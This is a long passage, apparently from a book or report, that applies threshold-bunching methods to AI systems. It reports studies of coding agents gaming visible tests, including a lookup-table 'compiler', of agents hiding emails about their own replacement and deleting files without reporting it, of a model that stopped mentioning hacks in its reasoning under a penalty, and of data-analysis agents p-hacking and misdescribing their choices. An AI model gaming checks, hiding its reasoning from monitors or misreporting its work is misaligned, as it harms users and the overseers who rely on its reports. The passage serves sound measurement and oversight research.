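The AI Act partly allows for both mistakes. A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. These powers weaken the incentive to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, because staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee lighter treatment. But the Commission can only designate a model it knows enough about, and a developer that never had to notify it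 has little reason to volunteer the evidence.

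## Coding agents graded by visible tests

Compute thresholds apply to the companies that build AI models, but thresholds also apply to the models themselves, because developers train and grade them with automatic checks. The clearest example is coding agents, language models that can edit files, run commands and read the results, and so can write whole programs with little human help.

Programmers check software with tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests can also supply the reward for training a model. The model attempts many programming problems, a computer tests each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. After training, an agent often works in a similar loop, writing code, running the tests, reading the error messages and trying again.

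A coding agent is rewarded when its code passes the tests, much as an importer pays less when goods fall under a low-duty tariff code. Passing the tests stands in for doing what the user asked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a checker of final answers gives an answer the same reward however the model reached it, including by guesswork or fabrication.

### Two wrong programs with the same score

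Suppose a user asks for a program that identifies leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 counts only if it is also divisible by 400. The agent can see three tests, which expect "true" for 1996 and 2024 and "false" for 2023. This program passes all three:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (1996, 2024)
```

It only checks whether the year is on a list copied from the tests. Another program might check whether the year is divisible by 4 and forget about centuries, which is an easy mistake to make. It would pass too. Now suppose the user runs four tests that the agent has not seen, for 1900, 2000, 2028 and 2100:

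| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leap-year rule | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 points |
| Divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| List of answers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |

The held-out tests show that two of the programs are wrong, but someone has to read the code to find out that one is a mistake and the other a trick.

### Thirty programs, tested twice

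*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. Developers can't carefully read that much code every time an agent produces it, so they rely on tests.

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and the researchers supply a reference program for each task that passes every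 test of both kinds. Their measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They also varied the search procedure, which selects the draft of a program that the agent works on next. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

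Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out results differed widely, so the visible results alone barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out results averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search procedure. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have larger gaps, although even the strongest models had some gap.

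The worst gaps were much larger on long programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only a tenth of runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer programs also had fewer visible tests for their length. Tasks under 10,000 lines had about one visible test for every 100 lines of the reference program, while those over 25,000 lines had about one for every 840. An agent could therefore get much more of a long program wrong without failing a visible test.

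### A compiler that did not compile

The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

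Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it chose the table instead, and would have done so whatever had led the agent to write it. The switch raised the visible score from 53 to 97 per cent in one step, so a researcher looking for programs that had barely reached a pass mark would have missed it.

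Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues also count this gap between visible and held-out results as reward hacking, although they say the agent was not hacking deliberately.

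### What the gap measures

Like the evasion gap in trade data, the SpecBench gap compares two measurements of the same thing, only one of which is open to manipulation by the party that gains from it. But two customs services count the same chairs, whereas SpecBench's held-out tests are harder than its visible ones. Suppose an honest program has a few bugs, so that each feature works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It passes 95 per cent of the tests that need one feature, but only

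0.95⁴ = 81 per cent

of the tests that need four. The gap is 14 points, although nobody has gamed anything. Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap reflects gaming because a correct program would pass both sets of tests. That is true of a correct program, but most honest programs have bugs. A gap of zero is not always good news either, since a program that fails every test also has one.

The larger gaps in weaker models may arise because those models are worse at making features work together, rather than because they are more inclined to cheat.

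Comparing programs written with and without access to the visible tests would be a better way to measure the tests' effect. SpecBench includes one rough comparison of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler for another project, under human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for agents that worked on the SpecBench compiler task with one of the search procedures.

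The comparison suggests that a 55-point gap is not inevitable on this task. It is far from a clean placebo test, though, because the other compiler had human help, it was 186,000 lines long, and about half of the held-out tests came from the test suite that had guided its development. Almost all of that compiler's failures were on invalid programs it should have rejected, which the suite did not cover.

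Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features. This should shrink the gap if an agent can build fully working software but the visible tests give it no reason to. In one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed. In those tasks, the agents' limited ability was probably the main obstacle.

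An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench gives stronger evidence that optimisation itself contributes. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each program ran by itself. The hidden measure was the speed of a whole AI training job that used the program. After 10 rounds of changes, 26 per cent of tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but not on the hidden one, and after 100 rounds 58 per cent did. A fixed lack of ability would not by itself produce that increase. But some of these cases may not be gaming, because doubling the speed of a step that takes 2 per cent of the running time saves only 1 per cent overall, which measurement noise can easily hide.

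### Settings with an easy way to cheat

The experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues depend less on ability, because the cheating they look for is easy. Two of their eight settings are easy and hard versions of the coding task with a mistaken test, and a third is the sales quota. The other five are:

- **Customer service.** The model should give every customer a link for rating its work. Gaming means leaving out the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones.
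- **Data entry.** The model has to summarise three articles, but one file is empty. Gaming means inventing a summary that passes the automatic check, which looks only at the format and requires 200 to 500 characters.
- **Email assistant.** The model decides which emails its user should see. Gaming means hiding a colleague's recommendation of a better email assistant.
- **Revealed score.** The model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points.
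- **Rewarded action.** The model chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one without it.

As a control, in some runs of the email setting the colleague recommends a replacement for the user's Slack assistant rather than for the model. The researchers measure how much more often the model hides the email about its own replacement than the one about the Slack assistant. A model that treats such emails as junk should hide both equally often. But the researchers count negative differences as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate.

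Grok 4 gamed the most on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which often uses automatic tests as its reward. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. (An increase of 170 per cent would turn a rate of 10 per cent into 27 per cent.) On average it rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

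This is consistent with SpecBench, where more capable models had smaller gaps. Ability helps an honest agent pass SpecBench's held-out tests, but in most of these eight settings an agent can't earn the top score honestly.

Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate slightly. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot.

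Two changes to the instructions helped:

- **A way out.** Telling models what to do if a task was impossible sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but not by the others on average. In the data-entry setting, it brought the rate below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 per cent.
- **A specific ban.** Telling models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had less effect on coding. Developers would rarely know in advance which tricks to ban.

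The sales result may partly reflect unclear instructions. Under the standard prompt, the model's "top priority" is to reach the quota, and it should "avoid" discounts over 10 per cent. The one valid sale leaves it about $15,000 short. If it then records a $33,600 sale at a 21 per cent discount, it has broken a rule, but a human employee might reasonably ask how firm the rule was. Although the quota is a numerical threshold, gaming need not produce bunching just above it, because sales come in large, fixed amounts. This sale would take the total almost $19,000 past the quota.

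### Rates in late 2026

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

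| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences mean little, because a model that cheated every time in only one of the 25 scenarios would score 4 per cent. But a rate of 62.8 per cent requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios. The range among Google's models also shows that the developer is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

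Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, so the tracker is a kind of held-out test. But a low rate there doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

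### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating. This works only if the reasoning keeps mentioning the cheating. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. Google published this description alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

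Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with hacking, fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. But features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

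These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation shows how they could fit together. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, like the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of openly discussed hacks would fall by only about 10 per cent. The 61 per cent fall in hacking terms would then come mostly from the model using fewer of them for the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought hacking was decreasing when it was in fact increasing.

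The fall in hacking terms is thus closer to a relabelling response than a real one, because the penalty discouraged describing shortcuts and the descriptions changed more than the shortcuts did.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since hacking can also increase simply because training continues.

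### Test settings and ordinary use

All of these experiments put models in situations where researchers expected some of them to cheat. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the behaviour it was supposed to, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use.

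None of the 19 studies rated highly on the last question, often because the settings were artificial. The review grades the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Only two studies supported that grade. They agreed, but the rates of hacking were low and neither study showed that it arises under natural conditions.

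The review searched for studies only up to August 2025, so it does not cover SpecBench, the eight settings or Gray Swan's tracker. Some of its objections still apply to them. In SpecBench, agents build large systems from scratch, whereas programmers often want changes to existing software. Two of the eight settings are multiple-choice questions in which the model is told which answer earns the reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that, in very rare cases, models wrote that they might be in a test. However, most developers hide some or all of their models' reasoning, and Google's training run shows that a model can stop mentioning something while still doing it.

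The rates also leave out how often ordinary work offers a chance to cheat. If one task in 50 did, a model that cheated in 8 per cent of those cases would cheat in

0.02 × 0.08 = 0.16 per cent

of all its tasks. With a chance in every second task, the figure would be 4 per cent. The benchmarks estimate only the 8 per cent, and they do so for opportunities that researchers designed, which may be more or less tempting than those in real work. They are better suited to comparing models, or the same model under different instructions, than to predicting how much of an agent's everyday work is sound.

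## AI data analysts and the 0.05 significance line

Coding agents also analyse data for researchers and companies. Unlike most of the coding tasks, this work has a threshold on a numeric scale, a p-value of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose people on a job-training programme find work more often than others, with a p-value of 0.03. If the programme did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in 3 per cent of studies.

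By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A result at 0.049 is hardly stronger evidence than one at 0.051, but it is easier to publish, so 0.05 is a notch and the p-value is the running variable. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one crosses the line. A researcher might switch to another outcome, leave out some participants or add a control variable, and each choice may be reasonable. But someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effects has a

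1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe a well-known case at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. Investigators found that the lab had often reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

### Published results and the caliper test

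Economists have looked for bunching at this line in their own journals. For *Star Wars* (2016), Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected about 50,000 tests from three leading journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the results just below 0.05 had been displaced from above it.

The caliper test checks for such a bunch by comparing the number of results in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the threshold, much as Sallee and Slemrod compared cars with ratings ending in .4 and .5. Without p-hacking, the two numbers should be about equal, so 120 results just below 0.05 and 80 just above it would be hard to attribute to chance. The bands have to be narrow because, when some effects are real, low p-values are more common than high ones even without p-hacking.

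The main difficulty is that journals can produce the same imbalance by themselves. Suppose honest researchers obtain 120 results in each band, and journals publish all the significant ones and two-thirds of the others. Readers will again see 120 significant results and 80 insignificant ones. For a 2023 study, Brodeur and other colleagues obtained manuscripts as authors first submitted them to a journal. The results already bunched at that stage, so peer review can't have caused all the bunching. But authors may have decided not to submit their insignificant results.

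With AI agents, a researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the result of every run.

### Significant findings where nothing happened

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at 6 and 12 months. They told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent could choose the outcome, the group of participants and the control variables. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

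If agents had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, about 5 per cent of their main findings would have been significant. The actual rates were far higher:

| Agent | Main finding significant | Of these, report opens with no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, report opens by saying the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% |
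| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% |

The individual analyses were statistically sound. In a related experiment, programs the agents had written gave significant results on only 4 to 6 per cent of new datasets that contained no real effect. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

The last two columns matter for deciding whether this is specification gaming. An agent that leads with a significant result and immediately warns that it is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests gives the user what they asked for without misleading them. The Claude models did this in more than half of their reports of significant results, and GPT-6-Luna almost never did.

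Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies. For two of these, they randomly reassigned who had received the treatment, and for the third they invented a treatment that never took place. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 per cent of the resulting 102 placebo datasets, including all 34 based on a workplace wellness programme.

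Agents may be more cautious when the question is narrower. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets and about copies with every column shuffled. The agent answered with a score from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes). On five datasets, its scores for the real data clearly favoured yes and mostly differed from those for the shuffled copy. On another five, its average answer was no. On the last, it leaned towards yes, but its scores overlapped too much with those for the shuffled copy to support that answer. The researchers still saw agents rely on whichever test was most favourable.

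### Running the agent again

A high rate of false findings shows that agents select, but a researcher with one real dataset doesn't know whether the effect in it is real. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method for that situation:

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and saves its analysis as a program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each of them.
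3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the program gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the same instructions and no memory of the first run, analyse subsamples from both groups. The researcher records how often they choose the original analysis.

If the results do not influence the agent's choice, it should choose that analysis equally often in both groups. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which it does so, a₀ the share of unfavourable ones, and p the original p-value. Then

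corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

If there is no real effect, a share p of all possible datasets would look this favourable. The formula gives that share among only the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. When a₁ and a₀ are equal, the formula does not change the p-value.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried the method on data from a famous 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. Fresh copies chose the same analysis on 12.6 per cent of favourable subsamples and 7.2 per cent of unfavourable ones, so the corrected value is

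0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043

This is 1.72 times the original, a ratio that Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding no longer clearly passes the 0.05 line.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90 per cent of the time in both groups on the same task, so its multiplier was 1.00. In 97 per cent of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. In one run it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19 per cent of replays, so it might have been recalling the published analysis. However, the multiplier was almost the same after the researchers disguised the data.

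Gunsilius and colleagues report that agents refuse to select in one setting and p-hack up to 100 per cent of their analyses in another. These extremes come from different models, since Sonnet refused on the minimum-wage data and GPT-6-Luna p-hacked on the wellness data. But Sonnet's own behaviour also varied a great deal, and it led with a significant result in 74 per cent of the simulated trials. A request for the "most statistically compelling" result may be easier to recognise as an invitation to p-hack than a request for a "compelling, defensible" one.

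An agent's account of its choices can be misleading. In another test, GPT-6-Luna looked for a link between immigration and public support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it wrote in its log that the comparison was "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained significant.

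### How well the correction works

The correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent in the simulated trials without effects, and from 97 to 5.9 per cent on the placebo versions of real studies. Part of this reduction comes from a cautious rule that counts a finding as not significant when the correction can't be calculated. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, the original analysis was not selected in any replay.

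The correction also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79 per cent of datasets, while the corrected test found a significant result in 50 per cent. With an effect of 9.6 points, these rates rose to 99 and 88 per cent. Replaying an agent hundreds of times is also expensive, and the three placebo studies alone took more than 24,000 replays.

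The method assumes that the agent's choices depend on the results in a similar way in small and large datasets, but many of the subsamples contained only a tenth of the data. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately enough for someone to tell whether two runs match. Finally, the instructions must stay fixed, because a user who sees a disappointing result and asks the agent to try something else adds a second round of selection that replaying the agent does not capture.

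Agents often try a simpler correction themselves by adjusting for the number of tests they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and its adjustment raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method raised it only to 0.053. The agent's count is a poor basis for a correction because it depends on what the agent happened to try, and it ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data.

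### Agents' p-values around 0.05

Gunsilius and colleagues also made a histogram of the p-values from almost 3,000 minimum-wage replays of GPT-6-Luna, as economists do with p-values from journals, and found clear bunching just below 0.05. For comparison, they ran the agent's original analysis on the subsampled data. Most of the bunching came from replays that had departed from that analysis, for example by measuring employment differently.

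This is good evidence that agents can bunch at 0.05, though it comes from one model and one dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues do not report a caliper test, and no one else appears to have published one for agents' p-values. An ordinary caliper test would overstate the certainty here, because it treats every result as independent, but all the subsamples came from the same 410 restaurants.

The researchers also recalculated each replay's result with other measures of employment, and with and without controls for the restaurant chain. Agents chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. But they still chose one standard measure of employment 39 per cent of the time when another would have given a lower p-value, so their choices did not depend on significance alone. Two other AI models judged 99.5 per cent of the analyses methodologically sound, so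 a reviewer who saw only the final analysis would rarely have found anything wrong.

Replay gives stronger evidence than a histogram because researchers can change the data and observe what the same agent does. Tax researchers can't rerun a Pakistani shopkeeper's 2009 tax filing with a different income. Replay can also test a single finding, whereas a histogram needs many.

It can also detect selection that leaves no bunch at the line. An agent that stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will produce a sudden drop in the histogram there. But an agent that runs 100 independent tests on data without effects and reports the smallest p-value will report one below 0.01 about 63 per cent of the time. Its reported p-values will pile up near zero and thin out smoothly, so a caliper test at 0.05 should find no jump. This is realistic because GPT-6.1-Sol typically reported more than 300 tests when it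 led with a significant result in the simulated trials.

### The range of defensible analyses

A p-value also doesn't measure how much the answer would change if someone else analysed the data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used agents to map possible analyses of the question about immigration and support for welfare. They ran agents with favourable, hostile and neutral views of immigration and recorded every analysis the agents tried. An AI reviewer removed analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392 of more than 6,000.

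About 71 per cent of the remaining analyses gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. Miao and colleagues compared them by z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at 0.05. The middle 95 per cent ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so a researcher could have defended either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Each agent tried about 100 analyses in 15 minutes, at a cost of $1.68.

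Miao and colleagues define an m-value to show where a reported result lies in this range. It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2 per cent of analyses have a z-statistic at least as low as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. The researchers calculated m-values for results that human research teams had reported in an earlier study of the same question. Of the teams' significant results, 40 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17 per cent of the agents'.

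Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried, and an unusual analysis can be better than the common ones. The m-value also depends on which agents produced the comparison set. Adding a few agents with extreme views could make an extreme result look ordinary.

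The m-value also measures something different from the selection multiplier. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the GPT-6-Luna analysis of immigration that had a multiplier of 2.42. The agent had chosen a fairly typical analysis, but it was more likely to choose that analysis when the result was favourable.

In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents assigned opposing views tended to report opposing results. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this effect, but it did not persist when they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. None of those agents with a favourable or hostile view reported a significant result that matched it.

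### The wording of the request

Newer models may ignore an assigned opinion, but the way a user phrases a request can still matter. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling such requests scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated when the study's design left more choices open.

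Balani and Panda tested whether the wording of a request also changes how a model describes results that are already fixed. When they asked for a brutally critical reading of a real, consistent effect, 97 per cent of the responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none after a neutral request. This was partly because the instructions told the model to look only for weaknesses. When asked for signs of significance, the model did not usually invent an effect. With a very small study that had found nothing, it instead became too confident that there was no effect.

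Similar requests occur in ordinary work. Meta runs an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users got this kind of help by asking whether any seven-day period had a significant result, or whether the agent could find a valid reason to leave out a particular date. Daley and colleagues do not say how common this was. Meta now checks completed sessions for such searches and advises teams to base launch decisions on measures and a duration fixed before the test.

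In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers checked the code and logs behind two papers produced by agents and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had replaced their initial, more marketable claims with negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that agents with a lot of freedom do not always select the more exciting result.

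A researcher who uses a language model to label data can also p-hack by rewriting the instructions until the labels support the desired conclusion. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their full instructions and analysis plan in advance, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards. That model serves as a held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the instructions to suit it. In two tasks where the true answer was known, about 73 per cent of the instructions and settings that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next.

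## Designing a bunching test for a trained AI system

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a bunching estimate for a trained AI model's scores. The closest result is the histogram in which Gunsilius and colleagues found an agent's p-values piling up just below 0.05. Other studies have looked at AI systems near a numerical limit but haven't measured bunching. For example, *LACONIC* (2026) trained language models to keep their answers within budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. Almost every answer may have ended just inside the budget, or short answers may have offset long ones, but the average alone doesn't show which happened.

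A researcher could borrow much of the design of a bunching test from work on school exams, which have pass marks, as many AI tasks do.

### A pass mark in New York

High school students in New York State need to pass the Regents exams in five subjects to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, and between 2004 and 2010 the important pass marks were 55 and 65. Teachers at the student's own school graded the papers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, examined 1.6 million results from New York City and found a spike in scores at each pass mark and a shortage just below it. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

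Dee and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores outside the affected range, as Kleven and Waseem did in Pakistan, but they took the limits of that range from the grading rules. Teachers had to regrade maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, and the marking scheme determined how far one more essay point could raise a score. The excess of scores above each pass mark was about as large as the shortage below it. The estimates imply that graders had changed about 44 per cent of the scores within reach of a pass mark.

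Two reforms helped identify the cause. In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading papers that had just failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts that converted points into final scores.

Bunching does not appear at every pass mark. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) applied a density test to university grades and found no significant jump at the passing threshold.

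### Seven steps

A test of an AI system could follow the same logic, except that the researcher would also control the pass mark:

1. Choose a task with a finely graded score, such as the share of 500 checks that a program passes.
2. Set a pass mark that matters, for example by accepting only work that reaches it, and tell the model what it is.
3. Decide on the number of runs beforehand, and keep the first result of every run, including the failures.
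4. Use scores further from the pass mark to estimate how many would fall on each side of it if it had no effect.
5. Repeat the task without a pass mark. No bunch should appear at this placebo threshold, just as none appeared among the light trucks that were exempt from the Gas Guzzler Tax.
6. Give different runs different pass marks at random, and see whether the bunch moves with them.
7. Measure the quality of the work on both sides of the pass mark in a way that does not depend on the score.

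The first step rules out many existing tasks. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents built AI systems and wrote their own test sets of about 8 or 12 items. Between 71 and 81 per cent of the systems scored at least 0.99, after about two rounds on average. With 12 equally weighted items, the possible scores would be more than eight points apart, which is too coarse for a smooth curve near a pass mark. Most of the results were also at the maximum, so they don't show how scores would have been distributed around a lower pass mark.

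Randomly varying the pass mark is the most valuable step. If half of the runs have a pass mark of 70 and the other half 80, the second group shows how many scores fall just above and just below 70 when 70 is not the pass mark. The researcher then has a counterfactual distribution without fitting a curve. The change in the parcel exemption offered a similar comparison, but here the runs are assigned to groups at random.

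The quality measure in the last step should not depend on whether the run passed. *AgentLens* (2026) plots quality scores for 1,815 coding runs, but the score includes a term for passing, so it would jump at a pass mark even if the work on both sides were equally good. Held-out tests avoid this problem, but they may not be sensitive enough, because a run that narrowly fails is nearly as good as one that narrowly passes. Suppose 15 of the 60 runs just above a pass mark belong two points lower, and their held-out scores are also two points lower. The average held-out score of the 60 then falls by only half a point. If held-out scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,300 runs in each of the two groups compared.

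Reading the work will often be more informative. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which sets out rules for auditing AI-built models of physical data, counts a component as gaming if the evidence shows that it adds variation to the output to get past a scoring check rather than to recover the signal. A reviewer can't infer this just from the component's presence and a higher score.

### How many runs

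Suppose a model has a pass mark of 70, and 60 of its runs score between 70 and 72 while 30 score between 68 and 70. The coin-toss calculation for the Gas Guzzler Tax works here too. If the pass mark had no effect, one would expect 45 of the 90 runs above the line, with a standard deviation of √(90 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.74, so

z = (60 − 45) / 4.74 = 3.2

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time. The simplest explanation is that 45 runs would have fallen just short, but 15 of them (a third) ended up just above the line instead.

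The same reasoning gives the number of runs a test needs. Let n be the number of runs near the line and g the share of near misses that moved across it. The number above the line is then n/2 × (1 + g), which exceeds the expected number by gn/2. The standard deviation is √n / 2, so

z = (gn / 2) / (√n / 2) = g√n

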